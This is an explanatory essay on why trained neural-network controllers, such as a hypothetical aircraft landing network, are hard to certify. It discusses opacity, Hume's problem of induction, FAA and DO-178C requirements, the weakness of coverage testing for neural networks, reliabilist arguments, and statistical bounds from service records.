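# Why neural-network controllers are hard to certify

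## Background: certification, opacity and the problem of induction

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands, such as a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot computer. For most of the history of automatic control, engineers wrote the rule that links readings to commands, and they could point to the part of the rule behind any command. A neural-network controller instead learns its rule through training, which produces a long list of numbers that hardly anyone can interpret. Such a controller may work very well for years, but engineers, regulators and philosophers disagree about whether that record is enough reason for an authority to approve it for work in which a failure could kill people. Part of their disagreement goes back to the problem of induction, an eighteenth-century puzzle about inferring the future from the past.

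### How a neural network becomes a controller

Control engineers call the rule that determines a controller's commands a control policy. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review from the particle-physics laboratory, Fink, Adiego and colleagues write the policy as *u* = κ(*r*, *y*, *t*), where *u* is the command, *r* is the value the engineers want the machine to hold, and *y* is what the sensors measure at time *t*. In a neural-network controller, κ is a neural network.

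The simplest neural networks are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed non-linear function to each sum (a common choice replaces every negative sum with zero). The results are the inputs of the next layer, and the outputs of the last layer are the commands. Without the non-linear function, each command would be a weighted sum of the network's inputs, however many layers there were. Once the engineers have chosen the layout, the weights alone determine what the network computes.

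A network's weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. A training program repeatedly runs the network on an input, measures how far the output is from a target, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would shrink or enlarge the error, and changes each weight a little to reduce it. The targets can come from examples. CERN researchers have used a network to approximate an existing cooling-tower controller, which chooses commands by solving an optimisation problem over a model of the plant. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of targets. The network tries out commands, often in a simulator, and the program adjusts the weights to favour commands that earn higher rewards. Fink and colleagues list steering a particle beam among the uses of this method at CERN.

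Engineers then usually freeze the weights, so that the network in service is the one they tested. A frozen network always produces the same command for the same input. Inputs that nobody has tried remain a problem, because small changes to an input can produce unexpected or unsafe outputs. Fink and colleagues point out that these changes can come from sensor noise or disturbances in the environment as well as from an attacker.

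Fink and colleagues also distinguish functional requirements, which state what the system should do, from safety requirements, which state what must not happen. For instance, a functional requirement might be that a temperature settles around 30°C, and a safety requirement that it never goes above 60°C. A few weeks of logs are decent evidence that a plant settles around 30°C. But the 60°C limit must hold in every situation the plant will ever encounter, and the logs cover only those it has already encountered.

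Suppose a manufacturer trains a network to control the last seconds of an aircraft's landing, when the aircraft has to raise its nose and slow its descent just above the runway. The network reads height, airspeed, rate of descent and position relative to the runway, and it commands the control surfaces and engines. The manufacturer froze the weights before the first landing, and the network has since made 10,000 landings without a fault. The engineers can print out every weight, but none of them can explain how the weights produce a good landing or describe the conditions in which they would produce a bad one. A certification authority has to decide whether to expect landing 10,001 to go well and whether to allow passengers on board.

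### What makes a controller opaque

A system is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot follow or explain its steps from input to output. In a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how these algorithms work at scale and how people reason. An authority can deal with secrecy by demanding the weights as a condition of approval, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and with lack of skill by hiring experts. The landing network would still be opaque, because even its makers, who have full access and plenty of skill, have no usable explanation of it.

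*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard philosophical account of opacity. The paper is about computer simulations, but its definitions also apply to neural networks. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and time and study may remove the ordinary kind but not the essential kind.

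Whether the network is opaque depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention. Every multiplication in the landing network can be inspected, and if only the multiplications mattered, the network would merely be tedious to check. But an engineer also wants to know, for example, whether the network is responding to height or to something that happened to correlate with height in the training data. Humphreys borrows a similar example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and nobody would find turbulence or temperature by reading it.

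Engineers made the same complaint long before the current generation of networks. Rodvold wrote in 1999 that developers generally learn little about why a network produced a certain result by inspecting its weights and connections, and in 2005 Kurd attributed the problem to a network's behaviour being spread across its weights. Both passages appear in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The post also notes that a system of 200 written rules may be easy to follow, but that this is much less obvious for one with 100,000. Hand-written software can therefore be opaque too, and a very small network might not be.

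Philosophers disagree about what causes the opacity. Humphreys attributes it to human limitations, but Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limitations of the people judging it. A certification authority can leave this dispute open, because on either account it cannot assess the controller by reading it.

### What certification asks for

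Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a product meets its safety requirements. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners. Its advisory circular for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. The manufacturer first works out what each possible failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it, and failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

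| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour, roughly | Assurance level for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
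| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

If a landing controller drives the aircraft into the runway too late for the pilots to do anything, the failure belongs in the bottom row, where the limit is one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. The FAA's standard, in words, is that the failure should not be expected to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type.

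The figure comes from a rough calculation. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, preparing to certify Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one such accident per ten million flight hours. Checking that total directly proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA has kept the number because, by its account, aircraft designed with the help of these values have proved acceptably safe in service, so the case for the target itself rests partly on past experience.

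The FAA does not treat a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient, however. A single failure must not be catastrophic, whatever its probability, and the calculation does not satisfy the agency if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. The probabilities apply to hazards that can be controlled statistically, such as parts that break at a known rate, and not to design mistakes, which the FAA calls errors rather than failures. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the agency accepts development assurance, which means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

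An assurance level is a grade for how rigorous that work must be, based on the harm a malfunction could do. The letters in the table are the levels in DO-178, the industry's guidance for airborne software, which the FAA recognises. If the landing network mishandles an odd gust, it has still computed exactly what its weights specify, and nothing in it has broken. Its faults therefore look much more like errors than failures, and the authority's main protection against them would be the assurance work that level A requires.

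An operating domain is the set of conditions in which an authority approves a system to work. The FAA wants an aircraft system to work properly throughout the normal operating envelope in the flight manual, and in the turbulence, lightning and rain that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet. For the landing network, the domain might specify runway lengths, a maximum crosswind and a minimum visibility. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its top claim might be that the landing network is acceptably safe on one aircraft type within that domain. Claims about particular hazards would support the top claim, and test results, analyses and service records would support the claims about hazards.

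None of these certification rules explicitly excludes neural networks, but few were written with them in mind. Fink and colleagues found only a few standards that address machine learning in safety-critical systems. IEC 61511, the main functional-safety standard for the process industries, does not cover the use of neural networks in the systems that protect a plant.

### Hume's problem and the practical one

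Suppose the manufacturer's safety case relies heavily on the argument that the next landing will go well because all 10,000 so far have. David Hume asked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), what justifies this kind of inference. In his example, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because all the similar-looking bread they have eaten has done so.

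Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the argument as a dilemma. When we infer from past loaves to the next one, we assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume allowed only two kinds of argument for this principle. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, establishes something whose denial is a contradiction, but we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change tomorrow. In an argument from experience, we would infer that nature will stay uniform from the fact that it has been uniform so far. This is circular, because inferring the unobserved from the observed already relies on the principle we are trying to establish.

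Hume thought that people expect the future to resemble the past out of custom, or habit, which works on them like an instinct, and he did not advise them to stop. He added that where custom is strongest, people do not notice they are relying on it. Someone who has watched a machine work perfectly for years may rely on it in this way. Later philosophers have offered many replies, some arguing only that the next case will *probably* resemble the earlier ones. Henderson reports that a significant number have accepted that the problem has no solution.

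Hume's argument, though, gives a certification authority no reason to trust an opaque controller less than a transparent one, because it applies to everything. According to Hume, people know all the laws of nature only by experience. The rivets in the wing rely on those laws as much as the landing network does, and so does a conventional autopilot, even though engineers wrote and understand every line of its code. An authority that rejected the network because of Hume's argument would have to reject every other aircraft as well.

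An authority needs to know why some records support prediction better than others. This question is separate from Hume's, and people can make progress on it while his remains unanswered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry on induction, *The Problem of Induction*, calls the task of distinguishing good inductions from bad ones the characterization problem. According to the entry, a rewarding general answer is unlikely, but interesting partial answers are possible.

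The landing network shows why partial answers are worth having. Its 10,000 landings could all have taken place at one desert airfield in still air, or at a hundred airports in every season, with gusts and wet runways. Hume's doubt applies equally to both records, yet nearly everyone would rather rely on the varied one for a landing in a winter crosswind. The number of landings alone therefore doesn't determine how far a record can be trusted. Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" adds the further difficulty that any record fits many rules that give different predictions for the next case.

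The FAA already partly addresses this problem by letting a manufacturer cite service experience on other aircraft as evidence that a system functions properly, provided it shows that the experience is valid for the new installation. When the manufacturer uses that experience to support the assumptions of a safety analysis, it must allow for differences in design, duty cycle and environment. Engineers can usually say which differences matter for a conventional system because they know how it works, but they don't know how the landing network works.

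### Five views

The dispute about neural-network controllers is mostly about this practical question, and people have taken five main positions on it. Some hold that a long record of success is reason enough to expect more success, even if no one can explain it. Others answer that no record anyone could feasibly collect is long enough to show that a controller meets targets as strict as aviation's, and that 10,000 landings is far too few. A third group holds that a record supports a prediction only when it comes with an explanation of why the controller succeeded, since otherwise nobody can tell which of the past conditions mattered. Many computer scientists and control engineers would rather replace the record with a combination of formal verification, a mathematical proof that the controller satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, and run-time assurance, in which a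 simpler, trusted component takes over when the aircraft is about to cross a limit. A fifth group thinks authorities should certify the development process by checking how the developers chose their data, trained the network and tested the result.

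## What software certification requires and what a trained network cannot supply

Aviation authorities have approved flight software for decades without knowing how often it fails. They rely on DO-178C, which has levels from A to E and sets out what developers must show about how they specified, wrote and tested a program. RTCA, an American standards body, published the first edition of this guidance in 1982 and completely rewrote it in 1992. DO-178C, the current edition, which RTCA produced with its European counterpart EUROCAE in 2011, only updated the 1992 text, so the method largely dates from then. The method suits programs that people write line by line, and a trained network lacks much of what the method depends on.

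### From a requirement to a test

Suppose the makers of the landing network had written ordinary software instead. One requirement might be that the aircraft starts its flare, the nose-up manoeuvre before touchdown, when it is below 15 metres and the height signal is valid. Under DO-178C, the developers would check that this requirement follows from what the aircraft needs. At levels A to C, they would also break it down into requirements detailed enough to code from, and record which code implements each one. They would write tests from the requirements rather than the code, and show that the program works on the flight computer.

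Traceability is the set of recorded links between requirements, code and tests. An inspector can follow these links down from a requirement to check that it was implemented and tested, or up from a piece of code to find out why it is there.

Structural coverage is a check on the tests. A tool records which parts of the program they exercise as they run, and higher levels require them to exercise more. The code for the requirement above might amount to "if the height is below 15 and the signal is valid, start the flare".

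| Level | What the tests must exercise | Tests needed for this line |
|---|---|---|
| D | No coverage requirement | None on this account |
| C | Every statement | Low height, valid signal |
| B | Every decision, coming out both true and false | Add: greater height, valid signal |
| A | Every condition, shown to change the decision by itself | Add: low height, invalid signal |

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe describes modified condition/decision coverage, the level A criterion, as the one that DO-178C reserves for the most critical software.

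Coverage also helps developers find unintended functions. Suppose a programmer left in a test mode that holds the elevator still whenever a maintenance flag is on. No requirement mentions this mode, so no test written from the requirements would run it, and the coverage report would show lines that never ran. The developers would then have to delete those lines or find the requirement or test they had missed. In *AFE 87*, the report of an industry research project on machine learning, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) use this combination of requirement-based testing and visible structure to support the claims that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else.

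### Why software gets a level but no failure rate

The probability limits for aircraft systems cover parts that break at a known rate, but not design errors. According to *Introduction to DO-178C* by Rapita Systems, a supplier of software-testing tools, this is because there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such errors. Redman and colleagues add that an aircraft's safety assessment treats software purely qualitatively, with the unstated assumption that the assurance work for the assigned level is enough to stop a design error from contributing to a hazard.

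Some tables of the levels, such as the one in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, give a failure rate beside each level. The rate is a limit on the failure of the aircraft function, and nobody derives it for the program. A reader might mistake it for a claim that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

Software has a failure rate, although it is hard to determine. A program does not wear out, and, as Rushby points out in *Aircraft Software Certification*, a bug that causes a failure will cause it every time similar circumstances arise. But the circumstances vary at random, so if a program mishandles one kind of gust, its failure rate depends on how often aircraft meet that gust.

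*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, tried to reconstruct the implicit argument in DO-178C for why rigorous development should lead to safe software. For many steps, Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason. At level D, for instance, developers have to show that the software's requirements comply with the system's requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to the system's requirements. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why this is sufficient and could only assert that it is.

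Experience largely fills the gap. Redman and colleagues defend the absence of a number by arguing that existing techniques have proved very effective at limiting design errors in conventional software. This argument relies on the track record of a development method, not of a particular product. Authorities expect the next level A program to be safe partly because earlier ones were. That inference is reasonable for programs with written requirements and readable code, since the method works on these. It is much weaker for a network that has neither, even if the developers complete all the same paperwork.

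### Requirements and traceability without written rules

Some requirements for the landing network are easy to state. The aircraft must touch down within a certain stretch of runway and below a certain rate of descent. Goodloe calls a requirement *actionable* when engineers can refine it into a specification precise enough to test or prove a system against. He gives recognising birds as a task that lacks such a requirement, because developers may have gigabytes of pictures but nobody knows how to write down what a cardinal looks like. Actionable requirements are often easier to write for controllers than for image classifiers, and Goodloe recommends concentrating on systems that have actionable specifications, such as those that warn pilots of a collision and tell them how to turn.

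The landing network's developers can say what a good landing is, but they have no detailed requirement that gives the right command at 8 metres in a gust from the left. They trained the network so that they would not have to write one. The intended behaviour at this level of detail is implicit in the training examples or the reward.

Redman and colleagues think that training data cannot currently serve as the specification, because the data may be incomplete and there is no guarantee that they represent the inputs the system will meet. The data also record only particular landings, so developers must hope that training generalises from them correctly, whereas a written limit on the rate of descent covers every landing. According to Goodloe, a network's response to inputs it has not seen is not precisely defined, so testing with held-back examples supports a statistical argument at best. Such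 an argument is hard to reconcile with the authority's expectation that the equipment will work in all foreseeable conditions.

The gap is narrower where a network imitates an existing program. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a small network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower algorithm. Collins and the FAA agreed on a way to show that the network complies with existing rules. This is progress, but Collins deliberately chose an advisory function at level D, where DO-178C requires neither detailed requirements nor structural coverage, so the agreement does not address the hardest objectives.

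Traceability fails more completely because, as Redman and colleagues observe, a network's weights and connections do not describe its intended behaviour, so nobody can trace them back to the requirements. For example, no single weight corresponds to a limit on the rate of descent. Training adjusted all the weights together, and each may affect landings in every kind of weather.

DO-178C allows for *parameter data items*, files of values that a program reads and that influence what it does. Holloway and Graydon list among the standard's objectives that such a file be correct and complete. A manufacturer that treated the weights as one of these files would have trouble showing that they are correct, because an engineer would have to know what each value should be. An engineer can check a file's maximum speed for lowering the flaps against the aircraft's limits, but nobody can say what the four-thousandth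 weight of the landing network should have been, only that training produced it.

### How a network passes a coverage test

A neural network meets coverage requirements too easily. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can yield 100% coverage.

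A made-up network with two neurons shows how this can hide a fault. Its inputs are height *h*, in metres, and rate of descent *s*, in metres per second, and its output is a nose-up command in degrees. The neurons compute *a* = max(0, 10 − *h*) and *b* = max(0, *s*). In a sound version, the output is 0.4*a* + *b*, so the aircraft raises its nose further when it is lower or sinking faster. In a faulty version, training has produced 1.2*a* − *b* instead.

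| Situation | *a* | *b* | Sound network | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m high, descending at 2 m/s | 5 | 2 | 4° | 4° |
| 15 m high, climbing at 1 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 5 m high, descending at 5 m/s | 5 | 5 | 7° | 1° |

The situations in the top two rows can serve as tests. The one at 5 metres runs every line and activates both neurons, and the one at 15 metres turns both off. Each neuron involves only one condition, whether its sum is above zero, so these two tests meet even the level A criterion for the neurons. Both networks pass both tests, but the faulty one reduces the nose-up command when the aircraft is sinking fast just above the runway and needs more of it.

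Coverage does not prove that ordinary code is correct either, and a program with a minus sign typed in place of a plus would also pass these two tests. But a reviewer who knows that *b* stands for the rate of descent can see that the sign is wrong and point to the requirement it breaks. A reviewer can do this with two neurons but has no hope of doing so with thousands. Programmers also tend to put different behaviours in different branches, so testers who must exercise every branch are pushed towards situations they had not considered. A network's behaviours are mixed together in its arithmetic, so requiring testers to activate every neuron does not have this effect. Goodloe judges this kind of coverage to be not difficult to achieve and not very meaningful.

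Testers could also require tests that cover every combination of neurons on and off. The example has four combinations, and testing them all would expose the fault, but the number doubles with each extra neuron. Redman and colleagues mention networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, that have 300 hidden neurons (those between the inputs and the outputs). That gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Many of them could not arise from any input, but testers still cannot simply work through the list.

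Without traceability or informative coverage, developers also lose their usual way of finding unintended functions. Redman and colleagues suggest a partial substitute in pruning, which removes the weights and neurons that contribute least to the output. Developers can often prune more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance. Redman and colleagues compare this to deleting dead code, but dead code can never run, whereas a weight that contributes little on the available data might matter a great deal in a rare crosswind. Pruning could therefore remove something the aircraft needs, and it doesn't ensure that what remains is harmless.

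Even thorough tests may be run on a different version of the network from the one that flies. Developers train the network on powerful computers, then convert it into code for a much smaller flight computer, perhaps storing each weight with fewer digits. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies, and that engineers have to check for these after integration because they cannot do so by examining software or hardware items separately. This is probably the most manageable of the difficulties here, because the trained network gives engineers an exact reference for checking the deployed one.

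### How the aviation industry came to recognise the problem

Specialists already knew about these problems. Rodvold in 1999 and Kurd in 2005 had complained that a network's weights mean little to the people who inspect them. Nusser, whom MIRI quotes, wrote in 2009 that people in safety-related fields distrust black-box methods, even when these are very accurate on the available data, because it isn't feasible to prove that they will perform well on every possible combination of inputs.

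The AFE 87 project, whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, compared neural networks with the aviation standards. They examined more than 150 papers but found little research on safety assurance. Redman and colleagues concluded that a network might be unable to meet all of DO-178C's objectives, especially those for detailed requirements, implementation, integration and verification. They called the current guidance "necessary but insufficient". The companies involved want to sell aircraft that use machine learning, so the conclusion is hard to attribute to excessive caution by regulators.

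A joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International reached a similar view a year later. Its statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed the standards for airborne and ground software, hardware and systems, and outlined what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the committee's worries, which include specifications that consist of data, gaps in those data, and unexpected behaviour that is hard to detect with conventional checks. The committee has since been drafting a standard that extends assurance to the data and the training.

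In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 229 research papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) go further, arguing that most earlier standards do not apply because the specification has moved from the code to the data and the learning process. This seems too strong, because a trained network still runs as a program on a computer, and a mistake in the program or a fault in the computer can still crash an aircraft. Redman and colleagues take a more defensible position by keeping the old requirements and adding new ones.

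### The objection that a frozen network is simple code

An engineer might object that these reports make a simple thing sound mysterious. A frozen network is a series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, and the program that performs them can be very short. It doesn't need recursion or memory allocation during flight, both of which the coding guidelines for safety-critical software tend to disallow, according to Goodloe. It takes about the same time on every run and gives the same output for the same input. Conventional landing software has thousands of branches and looks harder to certify.

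Much of this is correct. Redman and colleagues list constant computation time and memory use among the benefits of deep networks, and they think existing standards already cover converting a trained network into code. They are less convincing when they suggest that claims of repeatability might not be trustworthy for a fixed network because its internal states may not be fully understood. A fixed network gives the same output for the same input, even if no one understands its internal states.

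But the engineer's argument is about the code, and a safe network can differ from a dangerous one only in its weights. The sound and faulty networks in the example could run on the same program. Fully verifying that program would show that the computer multiplies and adds correctly, but not whether the weights are suitable for landing an aircraft.

In Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction, the case for a piece of software depends both on the code satisfying its requirements and on the requirements being a satisfactory refinement of what the system needs. They warn that software could satisfy its requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function. A manufacturer could write the weights into the requirements, so that the code must compute exactly this network. It would then be fairly easy to show that the code complies, but the manufacturer would still have the original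 problem of showing that a long list of weights is a satisfactory account of how to land.

Numbers produced by training can still be acceptable in a certified controller. Redman and colleagues describe using machine learning as a design aid to choose the gains of a conventional flight controller, which are the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to an error. Engineers then fix the gains and apply the usual tests, including gain and phase margins, which measure how far a feedback loop is from instability. A network that replaces the whole controller lacks the familiar structure that lets engineers check the controller without tracing how training produced the numbers.

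Determinism lets engineers reproduce a failure and gives mathematicians a fixed function to prove things about. The AFE 87 project concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that stop learning before they enter service. Because the weights are frozen, all 10,000 landings come from the same function, so the manufacturer can at least present them as the record of one product. Such a record could be useful under DO-178C. According to a research report for the FAA, developers may offer service history, with acceptable justification, as an alternative way to satisfy one or several objectives.

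## The view that a good record is reason enough

Some philosophers, many of whom write about medicine, would give service records a much larger role than DO-178C does. They think the manufacturer does not have to explain how the landing network's weights produce good landings, because 10,000 good landings are already a reason to expect another.

### Reliability without explanation

The view draws on process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). According to Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The believer does not need to know how the process works. Most people can't explain how their eyes and brain turn light into the belief that there is a chair in front of them, but they are justified in believing it because vision in good light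 is usually accurate.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) illustrates the theory with an espresso machine, an example it credits to Goldman. One good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine "can normally produce a good espresso for you tomorrow". To tell the two machines apart, the drinker needs a record of past cups but doesn't need to know how the machines work. A machine that makes a good cup half the time will make ten in a row only about once in a thousand runs of ten, so ten good cups in a row are fairly strong evidence that a machine is better than that.

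A reliabilist can also answer Hume by saying that if inferring the future from the past usually works, people who do it are justified, even though they cannot prove that it works without arguing in a circle. But checking whether it usually works requires the same kind of inference.

A certification authority faces a milder version of this difficulty. The landing network may be reliable, but the authority cannot approve it on the chance that it is. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues more generally that people responsible for a computer system cannot simply assume its results are correct, since an error could easily have serious moral and legal consequences. To deal with this, Durán and Formanek modify Goldman's theory to require that anyone who uses a method to establish that a system is reliable also have reasons to trust the method. They admit that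 they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

### What counts towards reliability

Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. They developed it for computer simulations, which are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense because they involve more steps than any person could check. They argue that researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. The belief can be as modest as "the results are accurate for their intended use", so the theory extends naturally to a controller, where the belief would be that the network's commands are right for landing.

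They name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. Verification and validation check that the program solves the intended equations and that its results match measurements. Robustness analysis checks whether models with different structures agree. In one of their examples, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one predicted an epidemic 5 to 10% larger. The other two sources are expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself, and a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.

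That history is mostly about techniques. A developer who chooses a network design that has worked in many earlier simulations can point to those successes, much as authorities trust DO-178C because earlier programs developed under it turned out well. The landing network's own 10,000 landings are more direct evidence, and would probably count as validation. Its makers could add a robustness analysis by training several networks with different layouts and comparing their commands. Agreement would make it less likely that the commands are a quirk of one training run, though networks trained on the same landings could all have the same gap.

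Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning. He and Karin Jongsma wrote in 2021 that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results because the algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the reasons that reliability provides as defeasible, meaning that later evidence can overturn them.

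*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) sorts the evidence into technical performance, sound scientific practice, and acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and testing. Durán considers good performance necessary but not sufficient. His main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs. They reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the pictures. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal on this basis, because the network is not connected to established knowledge about crime.

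The example is less damaging to the landing network's record than it looks. "Criminal" is a contested category, and a photograph's label may reflect how police and courts treated someone, whereas an aircraft's touchdown within a certain stretch of runway can be measured. But Durán also warns that developers can artificially produce high accuracy by selecting the data and settings. An airline that used the network only on days when landing was easy would have done something similar, perhaps without meaning to.

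Durán says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He defines it as a propensity to give good results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. So even the leading philosophical defender of trusting opaque algorithms would want evidence beyond 10,000 landings in still air, although he would not require anyone to explain the weights.

### The comparisons with drugs and pilots

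The most persuasive examples of relying on a record without an explanation come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Explanations have sometimes led doctors to harm their patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though their developers usually have a plausible account of why they should work.

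If a well-tested opaque system outperforms one that people can explain, choosing the explainable one also harms people. Some authors have called this preference a "lethal prejudice" in medicine, and Joshua Hatherley and his co-authors have defended interpretability against this charge. The charge applies to flying too. If the landing network handled gusts better than a conventional autopilot, an authority that rejected it would be accepting some accidents it could have prevented.

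Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and questions whether there is a "black box problem" at all. She argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes it hard to say when a system meets the demand. People usually want an interpretation for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and she thinks they should concentrate on those purposes. A certification authority's purpose is safety, so on her argument it should treat an explanation of the weights as one possible way to show that landings will be safe, and accept others that work equally well.

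Durán and Jongsma add that seeing inside an algorithm is not a sufficient reason to trust it, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their 2021 paper. This is true, but transparency can still be very useful. The faulty two-neuron network in the previous section would crash an aircraft, but a reviewer can reject it quickly because it is completely transparent.

Pilots are the other popular comparison. An airline captain's brain is at least as opaque as the landing network, and examiners don't inspect it. In the United States, a pilot generally qualifies for an airline transport certificate by logging 1,500 flight hours and passing written and practical tests. A record of 1,500 hours can't establish that a pilot will make a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours, and nobody expects it to. It seems unfair to demand much more of a network with 10,000 landings.

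Experts may also have too much faith in human judgement. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London says that medical professionals routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue actuarial methods. Pilots might do the same, though his evidence is about doctors.

### The statistical licence

Statisticians can make the case precise without any theory of justification. Suppose the manufacturer freezes the network, tests it on *n* landings and records the fraction that fail. Suppose also that the test landings and all future ones are independent draws from one distribution, as if someone picked the wind, runway and aircraft load for each landing at random by the same rule. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, then limits how far the observed failure rate is likely to be from the true one:

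P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the 95% confidence margin, ε = √(ln 40 ÷ (2*n*)). For 10,000 landings, this is √(3.69 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.0136. The observed failure rate will therefore be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate in at least 95% of samples of this size.

The formula does not depend on how the network works. It would apply equally to a written program or a pilot whose behaviour stayed fixed. If the assumptions hold, the network's opacity does not affect the inference, and this is probably the best argument for the record view.

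The margin is wide for a landing system, however. With no failures in 10,000 landings, the formula still allows a true failure rate of up to 1.4%, or about 136 failures in the next 10,000. A calculation designed for failure-free records gives a lower maximum, but it is still far above aviation's limits. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many landings.

The assumption of independence can easily fail. Suppose the network made 20 landings a day at one airport, and each day's landings all succeeded or all failed because of the weather. The 10,000 landings would then amount to only 500 independent trials, and the margin would be about 6 percentage points.

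The other assumption, that past and future landings come from one distribution, is Hume's Uniformity Principle in statistical form. An authority can make it true in a simulator by drawing conditions at random from the operating domain and testing the network in them. The bound then applies to simulated landings drawn in the same way. To extend it to real landings, someone still has to argue that the simulator resembles real flight and that airlines will meet those conditions about as often as the simulator produced them.

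### What standards require of a proven component

Engineers have long made arguments from operating records, some of them very ambitious. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls evaluating one such claim for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. An American company and its partner argued that their software was suitable for new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

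IEC 61508, a general international standard for the safety of electronic systems, lets engineers treat a component as "proven in use" under certain conditions. Cristal Standards (2026), a company that publishes guidance on the standard, lists four of these conditions. The landing network would meet them to varying degrees.

| Condition | How the landing network fares |
|---|---|
| A documented and stable operating history | Met, if the airline logged all 10,000 landings |
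| An operating environment that matches the intended use | Met only for the kinds of landing in the log |
| No significant design change during the period | Met while the weights stay frozen |
| Failures recorded, classified and investigated | Difficult, because engineers may be unable to explain a bad landing |

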